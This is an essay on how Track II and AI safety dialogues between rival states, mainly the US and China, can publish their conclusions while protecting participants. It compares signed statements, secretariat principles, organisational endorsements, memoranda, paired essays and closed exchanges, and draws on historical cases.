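In 2023 Guest and colleagues warned that AI safety dialogues could cause two similar harms. Outsiders might think the participants were dealing improperly with an adversary, which could hurt the participants' careers or credibility. Officials might also see the meetings as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. These were warnings, not reports of actual cases, but critics made both accusations against the Indian members of the Siachen group.

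Guest and colleagues also explain why a government's private approval gives participants limited protection. They don't think organisers can keep attendance secret from governments, or should try to. But even a government that knew about a meeting from the start may avoid a participant after a public backlash. They cite US president Lyndon Johnson's administration, which kept away from Pugwash because it feared attacks for dealing with communists. A scientist who tells the ministry before signing a statement may therefore still be shunned by it once the press takes an interest.

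Travel is already harder for some people a convener would want to invite. In March 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. In May 2025 the US State Department announced it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including students in "critical fields". Both measures affect where a group can meet and who can come back to revise a joint statement, though neither concerns such statements directly.

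Funding is a more direct concern for American academics. In 2025 the US House of Representatives included the SAFE Research Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently collaborated with researchers tied to certain Chinese institutions, but Congress left it out of the final law. Even though a joint statement isn't a research project, a cautious university lawyer might advise a young professor to keep their name off one, because it is a dated public document with American and Chinese names on it.

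Guest and colleagues expect some institutions to keep their staff away from dialogues for fear of giving rivals technical insights. A public statement may help by showing employers that the group discussed limits on AI rather than how to build it. But employers can't tell from the statement what participants said privately. The risk is probably greatest for engineers at AI companies, who know the most about unreleased systems and can lose their jobs more easily than tenured professors.

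None of these measures targeted people for signing a joint statement, and they are not evidence that anyone has suffered for signing one at IDAIS. Bengio, Russell and Yao have kept signing, from the first statement in 2023 to the London one in 2026, which is mildly reassuring. But they are among the most famous people in their field, so their experience is little evidence of how a junior researcher would fare. Someone who got into trouble after one meeting might also decline the next invitation, and nobody could tell the reason from a missing name.

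The content of the IDAIS statements has probably helped to protect the signatories. A rule that no AI system should copy itself without approval would apply equally to both countries, and neither would have to give up something it already holds, as it might in a territorial dispute. A limit on the size of new models would be harder to defend. If American companies were six months ahead, an equal limit would erase their lead, and critics in Washington could call it a concession to China. If the limit instead froze everyone at their present level, critics in Beijing could say that it made the American lead permanent. The American signatories would be exposed to the first criticism and the Chinese signatories to the second, even if all of them had supported the limit for safety reasons.

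## What can a dialogue publish instead of a signed statement?

Leaving out signatures isn't enough to protect a group's members. When the Siachen group did this, its critics treated the list of participants as a list of signatories. Members are better protected if readers can see at once who is responsible for the text. Organisers have tried several approaches, from adopting principles on their own to holding talks that produce no public text.

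### Principles that the organisers adopt themselves

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. Ten weeks later five of the organisers published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The text begins "We, the Secretariat, adopt the following principles", and the Secretariat cites "deliberations among more than 100 experts" as its basis. The text names no participants other than those five organisers.

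The Secretariat is therefore responsible for the principles, and a participant who dislikes one of them can truthfully tell her employer that she did not adopt it. This was probably useful at Asilomar, where the guests included people from governments, national laboratories and AI companies (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). Some of them would have found the text hard to sign. Under the second principle, governments should deploy new command systems for nuclear weapons only if someone has shown that the systems reduce the risk of nuclear use. Under the fourth, the legal and financial obligations of AI companies should reflect the "overriding priority" of preventing extinction, and a company's lawyers would want to know what those obligations might cost before an employee signed.

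However, a secretariat could write "on the basis of deliberations" whether nearly everyone in the room supported the principles or a third opposed them. The organisers don't say in the text whether participants saw a draft. In their companion essay, the same five people write that the principles "arose from" the conference, which sounds more collective than "We, the Secretariat". A journalist who read only the essay might report that 100 experts had agreed on the principles. It is safer to treat them as the considered view of five specialists who had just listened to many others.

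This form arguably protects participants only by giving the convener more control. Participants cannot withhold their signatures to get the text changed, because nobody signs it. The convener still benefits from their attendance, because mentioning 100 experts gives the principles more authority than five authors would give them alone.

Conveners can reply that they take all the blame along with this control, so critics know who is responsible if a principle turns out to be foolish. A convener may shape a signed statement just as much, but readers see only the famous names. The secretariat's text at least makes its origin clearer.

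This reply is right about honesty, but it doesn't help the participant who disagrees and finds her conference cited in support of a view she rejects. A convener could fix most of the problem with little effort by sending everyone the draft, allowing a week for objections, and printing any that remain. A convener who is unwilling to do that should leave the number of experts out of the opening sentence.

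### Recommendations that organisations endorse

The non-profit INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, host the INHR/CNAS dialogue, which brings together experts from China, the United States and eleven other countries, mainly to discuss military AI. Its working group on AI and biotechnology, which first met in May 2024, produced *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*. According to the introduction, the recommendations are "informed by expert discussions and input" from the members, but "do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants".

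Such disclaimers are common. The Mitvim Institute's *International Involvement towards Israeli-Palestinian Conflict Resolution* (2017), which summarises a discussion among Israeli organisations, states that it "does not necessarily reflect consensus among participants". This wording protects everybody, but it doesn't show readers who supports the text.

The INHR/CNAS group solved this by asking organisations to sign instead of individuals, and fifteen did. Four have a base in China, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and four have one in the United States. Russian experts take part in the dialogue, but no Russian organisation signed. A reader can therefore cite the recommendations as a position that Chinese and American institutions share, but not as a Russian one.

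An organisation's name hides individuals only if the organisation is large. If an institute has six employees and only one works on biosecurity, its endorsement more or less identifies the participant. Using organisational endorsements also favours people who can get them quickly. The director of a small centre can decide quickly, while a professor at a large university may wait months for an answer.

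According to a note at the end, experts from the Center for a New American Security "participated in the drafting process", but the center doesn't endorse the recommendations because it never endorses anything as an institution. Dialogues rarely make this kind of arrangement public. It is a reasonable one, and readers can take it into account because the organisers disclosed it.

The fifteen organisations ask for less than the Asilomar Secretariat does. They recommend, for instance, that governments "consider the utility of mandates" and consider when it might be appropriate to regulate open-source models. The heading of every Asilomar principle contains the word "must". The difference is probably partly because a text gets weaker as more people have to answer for it, but principles are also usually more absolute than policy advice. The recommendations do include a few firm demands, such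 as that governments require regular safety evaluations for the most serious biological risks.

### Papers and memoranda that participants write

Herbert Kelman's Israeli–Palestinian working group wrote long papers and credited them in different ways. The first paper, on Palestinian refugees, appeared in May 1998 as *The Palestinian Refugee Problem and the Right of Return*, under the names of one Israeli and one Palestinian (Alpher and Shikaki, 1998). A journal printed it in February 1999 as *Concept paper*, with twelve names that included Kelman and his co-chair Nadim Rouhana (Alpher, Ben-Dor and colleagues, 1999). The December 1999 paper on future relations listed eight members as authors and Kelman only as editor.

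When a paper carries two names, those two people take most of the criticism, but each community can see that one of its members was involved. Listing twelve names spreads the risk but also reveals who belongs to the group. Listing the third party among the authors is more candid about its role, but it invites the complaint that Harvard wrote the paper. Four of the twelve, Joseph Alpher, Gabriel Ben-Dor and the two co-chairs, are not among the December authors. Alpher and Ben-Dor may simply have left the group.

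The group wrote for decision makers, scholars and the general public, and hoped to frame the refugee question so that it would be easier to negotiate. Ma'oz and colleagues report that the full group "substantially modified" the subcommittee's outline for the December paper and discussed the text at five more plenary meetings. The December paper refers readers to the earlier refugee paper for ways to carry out an agreement, so the first paper was useful for the second. It is much harder to show that official negotiators used either one.

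The Inter-Tajik Dialogue left more of the writing to its participants. It began in March 1993, in the middle of Tajikistan's civil war, when supporters of the government and the opposition had almost no other contact. Three Americans and three Russians moderated the meetings. Mullojanov, who was a member, writes in *Tajikistan's Peace Process* (2023) that the participants set the agenda and the moderators did not interfere in the substance. An "editing group" of several participants would have a draft memorandum ready by the end of the second day. Everyone finalised and approved it on the third day, and it then went to officials, other interested people and the press.

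The group waited a year before writing its first memorandum. Conciliation Resources' *Inter-Tajik Dialogue* dates it to the sixth meeting, in March 1994, a month before the United Nations began to mediate official talks. The participants recommended four working groups for the negotiators, to deal with problems such as refugees, political change, disarmament and the economy. The commission that carried out the 1997 peace agreement also had four sub-commissions, which Slim (2005), in *The Sustained Dialogue Process in Tajikistan*, lists as political, legal, military and refugee affairs. Three of the four subjects match, so the memorandum may have shaped the commission. But most civil wars leave behind refugees, fighters and a dispute over power, and officials could have arrived at the same division without help.

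There is better evidence that people carried the Dialogue's ideas into the official talks. One government delegate and two opposition delegates at the first round of UN talks also belonged to the Dialogue. Mullojanov estimates that at least 20 to 30% of the official teams had links to it.

The dates also suggest that the memoranda mattered less at the start than what the government's supporters reported back. The government accepted the UN's invitation in February 1994, after the Dialogue's fifth meeting and before its first memorandum, although a senior Tajik official later said that after six meetings nobody could credibly argue that negotiation was impossible. In January, supporters of the government had questioned the opposition members about their new platform for two days and then promised to report back. If the Dialogue influenced the decision to negotiate, it did so mainly through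 those reports.

Later ideas had mixed success. The Dialogue began discussing a transitional period in March 1995, and the peace agreement included one. From that summer, the participants recommended a forum where Tajikistan's regions and parties could discuss the country's future. The president and the opposition leader agreed to it in 1996, but nobody set it up. Mullojanov took part in the Dialogue and Slim worked for an institute that promotes the method, so both may be inclined to credit it. Conciliation Resources considers it almost impossible to say which of many influences changed a government's mind.

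### Separate accounts from each side

Rivals can also publish paired essays without agreeing on anything. An American and a Chinese author would each answer the same questions and be responsible only for their own text. The convener would choose the questions and the length but would have little say over the content.

A dialogue can publish a separate account from each side, and an annual US–China meeting on nuclear weapons has done this in part. About 80 experts, officials and military officers attended its eleventh round in Beijing, all in a private capacity and off the record. Three Americans then wrote *Conference report of the 11th China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2019), labelled "US Perspectives". The label should keep readers from mistaking the report for a joint text, and a Chinese participant who objects to it can write their own. Publishing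 a Chinese account next to it would let readers compare the two.

The main danger with paired essays is that each author writes for the audience at home. A possible remedy comes from Kelman's workshops, where he had each side summarise the other's concerns and accept corrections. Each essayist could likewise include a paragraph on what the other side fears, probably the most valuable one in the essay, and let the other author correct it before publication.

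### Closed exchanges

The US National Academy of Sciences agreed with its Soviet counterpart to publish nothing about their meetings. It founded its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980, when, according to the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues*, the two governments were not talking to each other about these subjects. In May 1988 the committee's chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, described the rules to about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing, several of whom had helped to build China's nuclear weapons. According to his notes, quoted in Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019), the Soviet meetings were "private without communiqués, joint statements, or public reports". Panofsky said that Pugwash also tried to influence public opinion, but that his own committee must not.

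The governments knew about the exchange. Panofsky told the Chinese that his committee kept US officials "fully informed". A document in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) shows that the Secretariat of the Central Committee, at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, approved a visit by the American delegation in December 1980, with five votes in favour, and sent an extract to the foreign minister. A closed exchange therefore protects its participants from newspapers and political opponents at home, but not from their own governments.

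It also leaves little evidence of what it achieved. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and Wang thinks the talks may have helped convince the Chinese authorities. In a case Wang examines closely, Panofsky's committee urged China to give up the idea of using nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as construction, and the physicist He Zuoxiu resisted. He Zuoxiu later changed his mind, but insisted that he did so because of the pollution, not Panofsky's argument. Wang concludes that the effect on policy is difficult to judge without more access to Chinese archives. When a Chinese participant asked in 1988 whether the committee influenced decisions in Washington, Panofsky answered that "we can't be certain".

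A closed dialogue can publish a glossary. In 2008 the National Academies published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security, and the committee is now working with a Chinese group of arms-control scientists on another National Academies glossary, *An English-Chinese Chinese-English Glossary of Cybersecurity Terms*. Participants can define terms without taking a position on policy, although agreeing on the definitions can still take a lot of argument. Such a glossary would have helped the IDAIS group in London, whose English and Chinese texts define "non-state actors" differently. Guest and colleagues recommend glossaries for AI safety dialogues too, partly because writing one together may build cooperation.

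### Devices that fit any form

One way organisers can reduce the risks of most of these forms is to name only some of the participants. Guest and colleagues propose naming the people who gain more from publicity than they risk, and announcing that the list is incomplete. Without the announcement, a reader who later discovers another participant may suspect a cover-up. The announcement also protects the people on the list, who can't know what a journalist will make of a missing colleague. But partial naming works badly in a small field. If a text names four of the five leading experts on a subject, most colleagues will guess the fifth.

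A group can also record dissent in a sentence such as "Two participants opposed paragraph 6 because they doubt that inspectors could detect a violation." This shows how many people disagreed, about what, and why, so it is far more useful than the general disclaimer in the INHR/CNAS recommendations, which allows for any amount of disagreement about anything. Recording dissent may also make the rest of the text more credible. The dissenters can stay anonymous, but they should approve the sentence, because a penholder who disagrees with them may summarise their reason badly.

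A dialogue can release its minutes later, once the political danger has passed, so that historians can see who argued what. Minutes by the National Academy of Sciences (1986) of a meeting with Soviet scientists that April are marked "PRIVILEGED" and attribute every remark by name. The US National Library of Medicine has since put them online. In them, one speaker gives the official position as a ban on nuclear-armed cruise missiles only, and shortly afterwards the Soviet delegate Kokoshin says that he personally would ban all cruise missiles. The American chemist Paul Doty compares a ban on chemical weapons to crossing a stream on rocks, and says the last step looked short to the Soviets but long to the Americans.

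Choosing the right delay is hard. Andrei Kokoshin became a senior official in Russia's defence ministry in the 1990s, so a ten-year rule would have released his private opinions while he was in office. A group could instead agree to release nothing until each speaker has consented or died, but some papers would then stay closed for half a century.

A dialogue can agree on press lines for the first week after a meeting, two or three sentences that every participant may repeat. These can prevent surprises in the press. After the two academies held a closed meeting in Moscow in 1982, the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson drew on Doty's account for its article *Soviets Pessimistic on Nuclear Arms Control* (1982). The article may have been fair, but the Soviet participants probably would not have chosen that headline. The press lines should cover the subject of the meeting, who paid for it,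 and whether the group agreed on anything. The group should also agree on an answer to the obvious next question, because a participant who has to improvise may describe the text as weaker or stronger than it is.

The last device is a note on the drafting. For an invented dialogue, it might read:

> Two of the convener's staff wrote the first draft after speaking to 15 of the 18 participants. The group sent in 64 comments. Four participants, two from each side, accepted 41 of them and refused 23. Everyone received the reasons for the refusals.

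This takes up four sentences and exposes nobody. Ma'oz and colleagues come fairly close in their introduction, but they don't mention what the drafters refused. The Tajik participants left a different kind of record. Saunders (1999) notes in *The Inter-Tajik Dialogue* that the first ten memoranda came out as a book in Tajik, Russian and English in 1997, so anyone can compare them with the peace agreement.

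### The forms compared

Nobody has measured how much attention officials pay to each form, so that column is a judgement based on a handful of cases.

| Form | Who answers for the text | Protection of participants | Weight with officials | Power left to the convener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Each signatory | Low | High if the signatories have standing at home | Moderate, because participants can refuse to sign |
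| Secretariat's principles | The secretariat | High if it names nobody else | Depends on the secretariat's reputation | High |
| Recommendations endorsed by organisations | The organisations | Fairly high, except in small organisations | Moderate, and higher if both sides' institutions endorse them | Moderate |
| Joint paper by named members | The authors, at least for its general thrust | Low | Moderate, though the detail can help negotiators | Moderate if the third party helps to draft |
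| Memorandum by participants' own editing group | The group as a body | Moderate | High if members advise or join official teams | Low |
| Paired essays | Each author, for one essay | Low for the authors, high for everyone else | Moderate, mostly as a guide to the other side's thinking | Low |
| Closed exchange | Nobody in public | High against the public, none against governments | Possibly high, but hard to trace | None over a public text, but some over the agenda |

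### Two invented dialogues

In the first case, ten engineers from AI companies in two rival states meet for the first time, convened by a foundation that half of them had never heard of. They want to discuss what a company should do if one of its AI agents breaks into computers in the other country, but each side suspects the other of collecting intelligence.

This group should hold a closed exchange and prepare a two-sentence press statement in case the meeting leaks. A text written by the secretariat would keep the engineers' names out, but they have no reason yet to trust the foundation with their ideas. If the foundation misunderstood an engineer, that engineer would hear about it from their employer. It is also too early for paired essays, because each author would have to defend a position before hearing the other side's reasons. Each side could instead write a one-page note for its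 own companies and let the other side correct how the note describes their views.

The engineers could also start a glossary. "Incident" would be a good first entry, since one company may count every blocked attempt and another only successful break-ins. The public would learn almost nothing from all this for a year or two, which is a real drawback, but a vague statement from ten strangers would not have told them much more.

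In the second case, eighteen scientists and retired officials have met twice a year for eight years. In four months their governments will begin talks on how to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, and three members of the group advise the negotiating teams.

This group should write a memorandum the way the Tajik dialogue did. Two people from each side draft it overnight, the full group revises it the next day, and the convener's staff only record the changes. The members know each other well enough to sign a statement, but the three advisers can't sign one without seeming to commit their governments. Staying silent would waste the opportunity, because the negotiators need proposals now, and each side would know that the other had read the same ones. The group sends the memorandum to both governments first and publishes it two weeks later. It names the four drafters and three other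 members who want the publicity, and states that eleven more people took part.

Suppose that sixteen of the eighteen participants want each government to warn the other of an incident within 24 hours. The other two, who have investigated such incidents, think that nobody can establish the facts that quickly and prefer 72 hours. The memorandum should give both numbers and the reason for the second. A negotiator who considers 24 hours impossible can then propose 72 instead of rejecting the whole text.
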